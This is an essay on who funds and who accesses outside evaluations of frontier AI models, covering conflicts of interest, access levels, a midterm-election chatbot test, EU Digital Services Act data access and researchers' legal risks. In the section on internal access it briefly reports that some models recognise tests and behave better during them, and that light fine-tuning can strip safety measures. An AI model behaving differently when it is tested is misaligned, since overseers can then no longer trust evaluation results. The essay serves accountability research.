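*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at ICML in 2026, traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Few outside evaluators are visible, and the same ones appear in different developers' system cards. Some receive funding from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their money comes largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would produce.

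The paper can include only what evaluators and funders disclose. It misses undisclosed payments, as well as evaluations that a developer hires a consultancy to do but doesn't mention in its system card. Developers could therefore finance a larger share of outside work than the paper reports. The paper also leaves out uninvited studies, such as the dialect test of Amazon's Rufus, unless a developer cites them, so its figures cover the evidence behind developers' own claims, not all research on their models.

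Some evaluators refuse fees from developers but still depend on those companies in other ways. METR relies on donations but accepts free model access and computing credits from companies it assesses. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it also competes with leading developers for staff. The salaries those developers pay therefore affect how much METR has to raise.

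Evaluators and campaigners also disagree about gifts from developers' employees. METR cannot accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, but AVERI does. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch, partly from such employees and partly from an AI insurance company. Brundage described the employees' gifts as a sign that insiders want more accountability. That may be true, but many employees also hold shares in their company. METR's stricter rule makes sense for an organisation that judges individual companies, and AVERI has less need of it as long as it only campaigns.

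### Other ways to pay

Developers' fees and donations are only two of the options, and each source of money gives someone influence over which questions evaluators study.

| Who pays | Who gains influence | Likely support for work on bias, labour or the environment |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer, through hiring and rehiring | Bias, if customers ask about it; little on labour or the environment |
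| All developers, through a common fund | Whoever runs the fund and sets its topics | All three, if the fund's rules reserve money for them |
| Philanthropists | A few large foundations | All three, if a foundation makes them a priority |
| Government | Ministers and officials | Depends on the government, and may change after an election |
| Customers | Large buyers | Performance for the buyers' own users; little on labour |
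| Insurers | Insurers, through the price of cover | Discrimination that could lead to claims; little else |

Developers have so far described outside assessment mainly as a check on safety. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, covers assessments that confirm claims about critical safety capabilities and recommends them "where appropriate". A developer following that advice would have no particular reason to pay for a study of data workers' wages, for example.

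Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so a company could no longer reward a lenient one. But the contributions would be voluntary, and they want the Frontier Model Forum to recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. Developers as a group could still influence the topics, or stop paying if they disliked the results. The proposal is also mainly about severe risks. A levy required by law, with a fixed share for societal impacts, would avoid these problems. A tenth of the largest contribution would be $5 million, which could probably pay for many studies on the scale of the Rufus test.

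Philanthropists can pay for evaluations that no company wants, but their priorities then influence what evaluators study. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, published a call for research arguing that tests of what models can do were not on track to play the role people expected. That concern is reasonable, but it directs researchers towards capabilities rather than subjects such as moderators' pay. Foundations that fund AI projects also do not necessarily pay to have them evaluated. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million spent each year on AI for developing countries, and finds none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. It makes the same criticism of newer funds that promise AI in the public interest, including Current AI, which started with $400 million, and Humanity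 AI, to which ten foundations have pledged $500 million over five years. These funders could require an evaluation with every grant, but they would still have some interest in a good result, because a failed project reflects badly on whoever chose it.

A government institute does not risk losing a developer's fee when it evaluates a system. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues add in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that it can use classified information, but they warn that it is expensive and does little to help private evaluators grow. Government grants to outside teams allow more experiments and let several teams repeat each other's work, though with less control over quality. The memo mostly concerns dangers such as engineered diseases, where secrecy matters more than it does for bias or labour. For bias and labour, the greater risk is political, since a government that dislikes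 the topic can cut the budget. Public agencies can also overlook a problem without any pressure, as NIST did with demographic differences in facial recognition.

Credit ratings offer some evidence on what happens when the users of an evaluation pay for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business at stake. A group of hospitals could pay for a test of how well a medical chatbot serves patients who speak different dialects. But each hospital would be tempted to let the others pay, and those that paid might keep the results to themselves.

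Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that pass an outside evaluation, but Koivula and Tlaie think this would require stronger liability laws and note that AI's worldwide risks are hard to insure. Insurers also care only about losses they may have to cover, so an insurer might pay for a test of whether a hiring tool discriminates, but not for a measurement of the carbon emissions from training it.

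### When developer payment can work

The argument for letting developers pay is partly practical, since they have the money. Thurnherr and colleagues also acknowledge an argument that developers should bear most of the cost because they gain the most from AI. In every existing market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited company hired its auditor directly. A developer that has to wait for a public fund may release its model before anyone outside has tested it. An evaluator with many clients may also lose more business if it is caught whitewashing one client's results than if it angers that client.

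Several safeguards make an evaluation more credible when the developer pays for it. The developer can pay a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result, and commit to several evaluations so that it can't drop the evaluator after one unfavorable result. The evaluator can refuse consulting work from the same client, limit how much of its income comes from any one developer, and exclude staff who own shares in the company. Dave and colleagues report that the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, has proposed minimum conditions covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside. California has also written rules on auditors' pay and conflicts of interest.

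Professional training for evaluators may help, but it won't be enough. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in or study AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for clients and the public. The interviewees disagreed about who should certify evaluators, and the researchers conclude that certification is no "silver bullet". They also recommend that training and standards show how evaluations serve a client's business goals as well as public accountability. That is sensible in a market with little regulation, but an evaluator that sells its work as good for business may find it harder to tell a client to delay a product.

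The auditors in Gujarat were certified, had limits on repeat work and could lose their licences, yet more than a quarter of their readings were false. Such safeguards therefore do little if the client chooses the auditor and nobody checks the work. Developers can most safely pay for tests that others can repeat, such as running published prompts in several dialects, because a rival team can expose a lenient report. Paying for a study of moderators' working conditions is riskier, because the evaluator may be the only outsider who sees the records. The developer could still pay for such a study if someone else chose the evaluator and set the question.

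### What an independence statement should disclose

Readers can judge these arrangements only if the evaluator describes them. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard summary to accompany an evaluation, covering who the auditors are, the scope, the methods, the resources and access they had, the integrity of the process, and how others reviewed the work. To reveal the conflicts of interest described above, the summary would need to include:

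- who chose the evaluator, and whether the developer considered or dismissed others;
- who paid, how much, and what share of the evaluator's yearly income this was;
- whether any payment or future work depended on the result;
- the value of free access, computing credits or other gifts;
- other work for the developer in recent years, including advice on the system under evaluation;
- shares, past jobs and job offers that connect the staff to the developer;
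- who set the question, and what the evaluator asked to study but could not;
- who owns the test, and who had seen it in advance.

Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and tests models, mostly for their capabilities, discloses more about its donations than about its work for AI developers. *Our Funding* names donors who gave $70,000 or more, usually with the amount. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about $47.8 million of the $50 million in listed donations, or 96%. The page also names companies that Epoch has worked with, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but it gives no amounts and may omit contracts worth less than $30,000, so readers cannot work out how much Epoch depends on any one developer. Epoch says that before taking on a project it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence. It also discloses that it invests part of its funds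 in AI and semiconductor shares, which give it a financial interest in the industry's success.

Who owns the test also matters. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 questions in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and can see the questions and answers for all but 50 of them. Readers need to know this when they compare OpenAI's score with a competitor's, just as they would need to know if a developer owned the prompts in a bias test.

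Even a short funding statement can be useful. Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes independent assessment of AI, states in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that it takes money from philanthropists but not from corporations, including leading AI developers. Readers would learn more if such a notice also named the largest donors, because a philanthropist may have made a fortune from AI shares. A general notice also can't cover ties that differ from one client to the next. When METR can't remove a conflict of interest, its policy is to disclose it in the report on the company concerned, alongside the findings.

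## What access outside evaluators need

An evaluator with neutral funding and no ties to a developer can still learn little, because the developer may let it see only what a customer sees. The seven main kinds of access, roughly from least to most demanding for the developer, are the consumer product, the developer interface, versions of the model without safeguards, the model's internal workings, records of training data and computing, usage logs, and interviews with staff. The order doesn't reflect how useful each kind is. For example, a researcher can't learn from a complete copy of a model how much the people who labelled its data earned.

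### The product and the developer interface

Anyone with an account can test a consumer product. Researchers tested Amazon's Rufus this way, typing in 720 prompts. Evaluators get the same answers as customers, shaped by any hidden instructions, content filters and web search. But they can't tell which of these affected an answer, and the developer may change any of them at any time. This access costs the developer almost nothing, but evaluators depend on the developer's tolerance. A Stanford HAI team that reviewed the policies of seven large AI companies points out that a company can restrict an account, and that many companies block requests or limit functions in ways that keep researchers from finding problems.

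Through the developer interface, evaluators can use software to send prompts. They can usually choose the model version and repeat a question hundreds of times to see how much the answers vary. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers collected 16 million answers. One of the researchers, Chara Podimata of MIT, said in an article carried by Fortune (2025) that such research should become "a staple of every election" in the United States. The interface usually leaves out what the developer adds to its consumer app, so the answers may differ from those ordinary users get. Developers also worry that a competitor could collect answers on this scale to train a model that imitates theirs.

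*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least the ability to query the system, because the answers are evidence about the system itself, however it works inside. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains that queries can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Suppose an evaluator sends 1,000 randomly chosen prompts and gets no demeaning answers. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a system with that rate has a 5% chance of giving 1,000 clean answers in a row. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million prompts a day would give 300,000 demeaning answers daily.

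Outside evaluators rarely test a random sample of users' prompts, because they don't know what people ask. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test questions can fix the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

### What seven chatbots told voters

A test before the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 depended on both kinds of access. Innovating for the Public Good, an American non-profit, commissioned the firm Dewey Digital to put common voter questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. No developer chose or paid the evaluators. The non-profit's founder describes the work in Gardner (2026), *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The researchers used the exact wording of popular Google autocomplete suggestions and asked about voting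 rules and every candidate in 63 close races. By late October they had analysed 151,872 answers.

In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave an outdated or wrong answer to about a third of the voting questions, Copilot to a quarter and ChatGPT to a tenth. The other four products averaged about 7%, assuming all seven answered the same number of questions. Across all subjects, including the candidates, 5.1% of answers contained at least one clear factual error.

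The researchers also asked some questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. When they asked about voting in Spanish, 32% of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

NPR reported the findings and the companies' replies in November 2026. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. Anthropic objected that part of the test had used its developer interface, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The non-profit said it had got similar results on the web interface.

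Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because an app can direct voters to an official source even when the model behind it has the wrong date. The reply answers the objection well if "comparable" means the error rates were close. The evaluators could show this by putting the same questions through both routes on the same day. About 170 questions through each would usually distinguish an error rate of one in three from one in five. Anthropic could resolve the question faster, since it knows which safeguards were active on each route. Errors that occur only through the developer interface would still matter, because other companies use it to build products and may not add safeguards.

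The test also has a limit that neither side addressed. People may phrase a question to a chatbot differently from a Google search, and the evaluators could not find out how many people asked each question because only the developers' logs contain that information.

### Inside the model

Outsiders can't tell why the Spanish questions failed so often. A filter may have blocked them, the model may have declined to answer, or a web search may have broken down. An evaluator could find out by repeating the questions on a version with the filters switched off.

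Evaluators can also use a version without safeguards to learn how much a good result on bias depends on them. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training a language model on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety measures. A model that writes demeaning stories without its filter is therefore a poor choice for a business that plans to adapt it. However, testing this version doesn't show how often ordinary users see such stories, and someone might use it to help write malware. A developer can reduce that danger by restricting access to named researchers on monitored accounts, or by switching off only the filters relevant to the study.

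Evaluators with access to a model's internal workings can inspect its weights and the calculations it performs on each prompt. They can usually also fine-tune the model, which means training it further. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who suspects that a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. With queries alone, the evaluator can only compare the answers given to conservative and liberal users, but internal access makes it possible to train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's internal calculations. If the classifier does no better than chance, that is stronger evidence than similar answers would be that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

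The same method could test whether a model that recommends jobs detects an applicant's dialect. A positive result would need a follow-up test, because a model may detect a dialect without using it in the recommendation. An evaluator could alter the model's internal signal for dialect and see whether the recommendation changes. These tests would not show how many applicants had used the system or what happened to them. By allowing them, the developer risks someone copying the weights, which most of its spending went into producing.

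As of January 2024, when Casper and colleagues wrote, the publicly known voluntary outside audits of leading closed models relied on queries and limited documents. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluators still often had limited access, little information and little time. The evidence from queries has also become weaker. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Both works concern safety, but a model that recognised a well-known bias test could distort its result in the same way.

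### Records, logs and people

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" for information about how a developer built and deployed a system, which even unrestricted access to the model doesn't provide. Training data, for instance, can reveal the cause of a fault. Casper and colleagues report that researchers examining widely used public datasets found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. An evaluator with the training data can also check how much personal information the model could repeat and whether it was trained on the questions in a bias test. Sharing this information may expose trade secrets or private details about people who never used the product.

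Any reliable estimate of a model's energy use depends on computing records. Suppose meters on the machines that trained a model recorded 4 million kilowatt-hours, and cooling and other overheads added 20%, for a total of 4.8 million. Training would cause 1,920 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions on a grid that emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, but 240 tonnes on one that emits 50 grams. An evaluator therefore needs to know where the machines were as well as how much electricity they used. If other customers shared the data centre, the evaluator also needs a rule for dividing up the overheads. Training records don't cover the energy the model later uses to answer people.

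Usage logs show what people do with a system. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.51% of American conversations on its consumer app concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked Claude whom or what to vote for. If the second figure is a simple share of the sample, it represents at most 25 conversations. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day more than 5% of American conversations were about elections or voting, ten times the earlier share. People were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judges and ballot measures than on prominent races.

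No outsider could have discovered this by prompting Claude. Combining the number of people who asked, from the logs, with the error rate from the non-profit's test could give a rough estimate of how many voters Claude misinformed. It would not show how many failed to vote as a result, since people seldom report back to a chatbot. Logs also carry the greatest privacy risk, because people tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers.

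Interviews can give evaluators information that nobody wrote down. Staff can explain why the company dropped a test or ignored its result, and can tell an evaluator which records to request. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that safety documents describe how a company intended a process to work, which may differ from how it works in practice. But employees may know only their own part of the work, and some will protect the company or fear for their jobs.

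To evaluate data and moderation labour, evaluators need to reach people outside the company. The developer's contract shows what it pays a contractor for an hour of labelling, and the worker's payslip shows how much of that the worker receives, but evaluators need to ask workers what it is like to read violent material all day. Workers need to be able to answer away from their managers and without being named in the report, because the contractor could dismiss them.

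Evaluators who work inside a company can combine several of these kinds of access. In September 2026, after the heads of several leading developers had called for such arrangements, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories ask companies to host evaluators from several organisations, give them full editorial control and let them describe the access they had. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees because tests of a finished model miss problems that arise during development. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argues that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive,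 Sam Altman, had promised.

These arrangements mainly concern safety. An evaluator working inside OpenAI to look for deceptive models could in principle ask what the company's contractors pay their workers, but has no reason to.

### Which impacts need which access

The table lists the least access that would give a useful answer on each impact, and what further access would add.

| Impact | Least access that gives a useful answer | What further access adds |
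|---|---|---|
| Bias in outputs | Product or developer interface | Internal access and training data can reveal the cause |
| Sensitive content | Product or developer interface | A version without filters shows how much depends on them |
| Unequal performance | Product or developer interface | Logs show how many people get the worse service |
| Privacy | Developer interface, for some leaks | Training data shows what else the model could reveal |
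| Energy and carbon | Metered electricity or computing records | Locations and request totals allow a figure for the whole service |
| Financial cost | Company accounts | Interviews explain how the company divided shared costs |
| Data and moderation labour | Contracts, pay records and workers' testimony | Staff interviews explain how the company chose and checked contractors |
| Election information | Product | Logs show what voters ask and how often |
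| Users' wellbeing | Consenting participants or usage logs | Surveys linked to logs, with a comparison group, help to separate cause from effect |
| Jobs | Usage totals by occupation | Employers' records show whether hiring or pay changed |

Most disputes about access concern deeper technical access, but this does little to help evaluators assess the items in the lower half of the table. An evaluator could study every weight in a model and still learn nothing about how much the developer spends on electricity or pays its moderators.

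### How to share usage data

The evaluators in the voting test would need information from private conversations to find out how many real users had received a wrong answer. A developer could provide that information in several ways without handing over the logs.

The simplest option is aggregation, in which the developer sorts the conversations itself and releases totals, such as the number of questions about registration deadlines in each state. Evaluators could multiply these totals by the error rates they have measured to estimate the number of wrong answers. As with Anthropic's Economic Index, they would have to trust the developer's sorting, and the totals might not separate the groups they care about. For example, a single total for all questions about voting would not help someone studying Spanish speakers.

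Privacy-preserving queries are more flexible. The researcher asks for a number, and software adds a random error before releasing it, so nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. In the strictest version, differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any answer by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε (epsilon) is chosen in advance. If ε is 0.1, the probability changes by no more than about 11%.

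For a simple count of people, this usually requires a random error of about 1/ε, or 10 in this case. An error of 10 hardly matters if 1,200 people in a state asked about a deadline after it had passed, but it makes the answer useless if 12 people in one county did. Small minorities are therefore well protected but hard to study. Repeated questions also weaken the protection. After ten questions at this setting, the probabilities could differ by a factor of 2.7, so someone has to limit how many questions researchers may ask.

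Another method gives the researcher no access to the real data. Casper and colleagues describe letting auditors design tests with complete access to a mock version of a model and its data, then submit those tests to be run on the real version. With usage logs, the researcher would write a program using invented conversations, and the developer would run it on real ones and return the totals. This works well when the researcher knows what to look for, but a researcher who never sees the real conversations won't notice anything unexpected in them.

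Someone has to read a system's answers about voting to judge whether they were right. Researchers can do this in a secure room, on a computer that shows them conversations with the names removed and prevents copying. Casper and colleagues cite nuclear inspection, which has more than 300 expert inspectors from about 80 countries, as a precedent for such visits. Removing names isn't always enough, because a conversation about a rare illness in a small town may identify the person. Someone must also check the notes that researchers take out, and if the developer does this, it could remove findings it dislikes. A university or a regulator could run the room instead.

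Users can also donate their own conversations. Many chatbots let people download their history, and European data protection law gives them a right to a copy of their personal data. With their permission, a researcher can link the conversations to survey answers about loneliness or work, which the developer's logs don't contain. But donors may differ from other users. If very heavy users are 5% of all users and 1% of them donate, compared with 4% of everyone else, they will make up only 1.3% of donors. The researcher can correct for this if the developer publishes how use varies across all its users. Donors also can't consent on behalf of the friends and relatives they wrote about.

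The best way to answer the voting question would be to let election officials check a random sample of a few hundred real answers from October in a secure room. This would give an error rate for the questions voters asked in the product they used, and would avoid disputes over testing through the developer interface.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

All these methods need the developer's cooperation, except for donation, which needs only a way for users to export their data. The European Union has a law that can compel it. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, gives approved researchers access to the internal data of the largest ones. The detailed rules took effect on October 29, 2025, and work as follows:

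1. The European Commission designates a service as a very large online platform or search engine. The threshold is an average of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.
2. A researcher consults the catalogue of data that the company must publish, and applies for the data that the study needs. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.
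3. The application goes to the regulator in the country where the company has its European base, often Ireland. Researchers can also apply through their own country's regulator, which gives an initial opinion. The regulator at the company's base has 80 working days to decide.
4. If it approves, the regulator sends the company a formal request that sets a deadline and the means of access, such as a secure room.
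5. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only because it doesn't have the data, or because access would seriously weaken security or expose confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator then has 15 days to decide.
6. The researcher gets access, carries out the study and publishes it.

The company doesn't choose the researcher or the question, and it can't deny access just because it expects a bad result. That solves much of the problem with Meta's election studies, in which the company decided whom to work with. The catalogue also helps address the complaint that academics could request only data they knew existed, though how much it helps depends on how fully each company describes its data.

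Access under Article 40 is slow. Issuing a request can take 80 working days, or 16 weeks, so a researcher who needs one issued by October 1 would have to apply by about June 11. The study must also concern what the Act calls systemic risks in the EU. These include effects on elections, fundamental rights, minors and mental wellbeing, but not a data centre's emissions or moderators' pay. A consultancy such as Dewey Digital would not qualify to apply.

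Article 40 already applies to some AI answers, because the Commission has designated the services that contain them. Two of the seven products in the voting test are features of Google Search, a designated service, so researchers could probably request data on how those features answer questions about a European election. The social network X, which includes the chatbot Grok, is also designated, and in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation under the Act into how X had deployed Grok.

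A stand-alone chatbot needs its own designation before researchers can use Article 40 to request its logs. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold. Passing the threshold doesn't trigger designation automatically, and that autumn the Commission was still assessing whether to designate the service. A designation that covered only the search feature might exclude the personal conversations that a study of loneliness would need.

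### What developers object to

The NTIA, the American agency that advises the president on telecommunications, acknowledges in *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024) that outsiders can do some evaluations without access but will sometimes need it. It also warns that researchers may face legal claims, developers may lose trade secrets or the ability to control misuse, and people may lose their privacy when an evaluator sees data about them.

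The methods described above address much of the privacy objection, so a developer that refuses even these needs a reason other than privacy. Totals and counts with added noise reveal little about any individual, and people who donate their data can consent to its use.

Trade secrets are harder to protect, because a person who reads about a training method can't forget it. Financial auditors have the same problem, and they work under confidentiality clauses and professional rules that punish leaks. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be more likely than auditors to leak secrets, since competitors regularly recruit them. Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, note that the largest online platforms already undergo yearly outside scrutiny under the Digital Services Act, although their technology is also sensitive.

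Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that effective evaluation must protect the evaluator's secrets as well as the developer's, because a developer that sees private test questions can train its model on them. A neutral body could run the test on its own secure computers, so that the developer doesn't see the questions and the evaluator doesn't see the model's weights.

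Developers have strong security reasons not to hand out copies of a model, but evaluators rarely need copies. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which evaluators run internal tests while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Some combinations of internal data would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights, so the interface must be designed carefully, and they recommend a procedure for settling disputes over particular requests. Evaluations of many societal impacts don't need internal access. While lobbying the EU in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as examining its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They are right about hidden faults, but Google's point is sound for a test of how a shopping assistant handles dialect.

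Outside evaluation costs money under any technical arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum says that fully repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and computing power, and that few outside organisations can do such work well. The developer's staff also have to prepare records and answer questions. A developer can limit the expense by giving each evaluator only the access that the question requires. A study of moderators' pay, for example, needs contracts and a few weeks of interviews but no computing power. A regulator could also reduce the burden on small developers by scaling its requirements to a company's size.

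### From access to evidence

In September 2026, as companies promised to open their operations to evaluators, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* examined how to make the results useful. An evaluator can spend months inside a company without producing evidence to support a conclusion about how AI affects people's lives. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* proposes asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

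In the voting case, the evaluators tested Claude's answers to popular search phrases, partly through the developer interface. To conclude that Claude misinforms a third of the voters who consult it, they would need to know that voters ask similar questions and get similar answers in the app. Anthropic's figures show that people rarely asked Claude whom to vote for, but a chatbot can influence a vote without such a request, for example by describing one candidate more warmly than another. Testing for that influence would take an experiment that varied the descriptions and then asked participants about their preferences, rather than more logs.

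Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that the usual fixed tests and short trials reveal little about how a system performs in real use, whom it affects or what happens as a result. Access helps evaluators study these questions only if it lasts longer than a single visit to a secure room. To find out whether a chatbot makes people lonelier, for example, an evaluator needs data on people from before and after they started using it, and on similar people who didn't use it.

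A developer that can end access at any time can influence what evaluators write. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's independence rules partly because they can't stop companies from using the prospect of future access to shape current findings. Researchers under Article 40 face less of this pressure, because the regulator decides whether they get access again.

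## Evaluating a system without the developer's permission

Researchers who work without special access have none for the developer to withdraw, and they don't need anyone's approval to publish. But they usually need an ordinary account, and the developer writes its terms.

### How a developer can stop a test

Anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, including a usage policy that lists what users may not ask the system to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed seven developers and found that their policies prohibit research into most sensitive flaws. For instance, a researcher testing how readily a chatbot writes hate speech has to ask it to write some, and the policy forbids such requests whatever their purpose.

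A developer can enforce its policy by closing a researcher's account. Longpre and colleagues know of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney, which makes an image generator. One artist lost several accounts there, without warning or explanation, while showing that the generator plagiarised existing images. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the bans cost hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to keep people from signing up again. It also added a threat of legal action to its terms.

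Because researchers often use the same account for other work, a ban can disrupt more than the study that prompted it. Some therefore wait to see what others can do without being banned, or choose a less sensitive topic. Longpre et al. learned this from fellow researchers who had gone ahead with such studies, so they cannot say how many others gave up the idea.

Two American laws add to the uncertainty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed the act in 2021, holding in *Van Buren v. United States* that people entitled to access information don't violate the act by misusing that information. A researcher who breaches a usage policy from a valid account therefore faces less legal risk under the act than one who returns after a ban. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits bypassing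 technical barriers that protect copyrighted works, and a developer might argue that its filters are such barriers. Researchers petitioned for an exemption to study bias in generative AI, but the Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from developers' control of their own platforms.

The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, told the news site CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council said that the law should explicitly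 cover research on bias and discrimination, and that real examples of abandoned research would help make the case. The closest case to an AI lawsuit against researchers that Longpre and colleagues cite is the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged in its defence that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to gather evidence.

Querying a system also costs money. If each answer cost half a cent, the 720 prompts in the Rufus test would cost $3.60, and the 16 million answers in the study of the 2024 election would cost $80,000. Some developers give researchers free credits, but the developer chooses who gets them.

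### A bias audit that needs several accounts

*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested whether ChatGPT answers people differently according to their politics. ChatGPT can remember facts about a user, which it selects by a method OpenAI doesn't disclose. Sharing one account between two users would mix up their memories, so the researchers opened a new account for each of two invented users with different political views, and a third with memory switched off for comparison.

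They could have used the developer interface instead of opening consumer accounts, but that would have made it harder to study the product people use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites a study in which the same prompts got different answers through the developer interface than in real users' sessions, because the chatbots had adapted to those users.

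Three accounts are easy to run by hand, but with only one account per invented user, a quirk of that account could look like an effect of politics. A stronger study might use 50 accounts for each political view and ask 20 questions five times on each account, for 10,000 chats in total. The team would probably write software to open the accounts and copy the answers, which would risk breaching the terms of service. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) includes bans on "automatic data collection" among its examples of terms that can deter research.

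Inventing users may also create legal problems. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) points out that researchers often hide the fact that an account is fake, because the platform might treat it differently if it knew. Even telling a chatbot "I'm a conservative voter" can be a misrepresentation. The paper also describes a study of discrimination in Facebook job advertising that required a researcher to pose as an advertiser.

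Studies of TikTok have run into these problems. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts, acknowledged that these might violate the platform's terms, and lost some data when TikTok flagged them as suspicious. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), researchers held four workshops with ethics and legal experts and identified 36 potential ethical risks. They ran as few accounts as possible and collected only public information to reduce the risk from breaching the terms. Limiting the number of accounts is sensible legally, but it also weakens the evidence.

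### Two conflicts over social media research

Longpre and colleagues fear that AI companies will use their terms of service to restrict outside research, as social media platforms have. In 2020, researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. Facebook told the researchers to stop, and in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its tools for studying advertisements. Facebook cited users' privacy and an order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. An official at the agency replied that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research. Facebook had not needed a court's approval to disable the accounts, and the official's reply did not oblige it to restore them.

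In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had reported on hate speech on the platform. X alleged that the group had collected posts in breach of the platform's terms and had improperly obtained other data, and it sought damages for lost advertising. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. The suit may still have deterred others. Longpre and colleagues cite a news report from November 2023 in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that its owner, Elon Musk, would sue them.

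Researchers who evaluate a system without permission need protection from both lawsuits and account closures. Facebook closed the accounts of the Ad Observatory's researchers, and X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate. AI developers have even more control over outside research than these platforms did, because a chatbot's answers aren't public and outsiders can rarely see them without an account.

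### The safe harbour proposal

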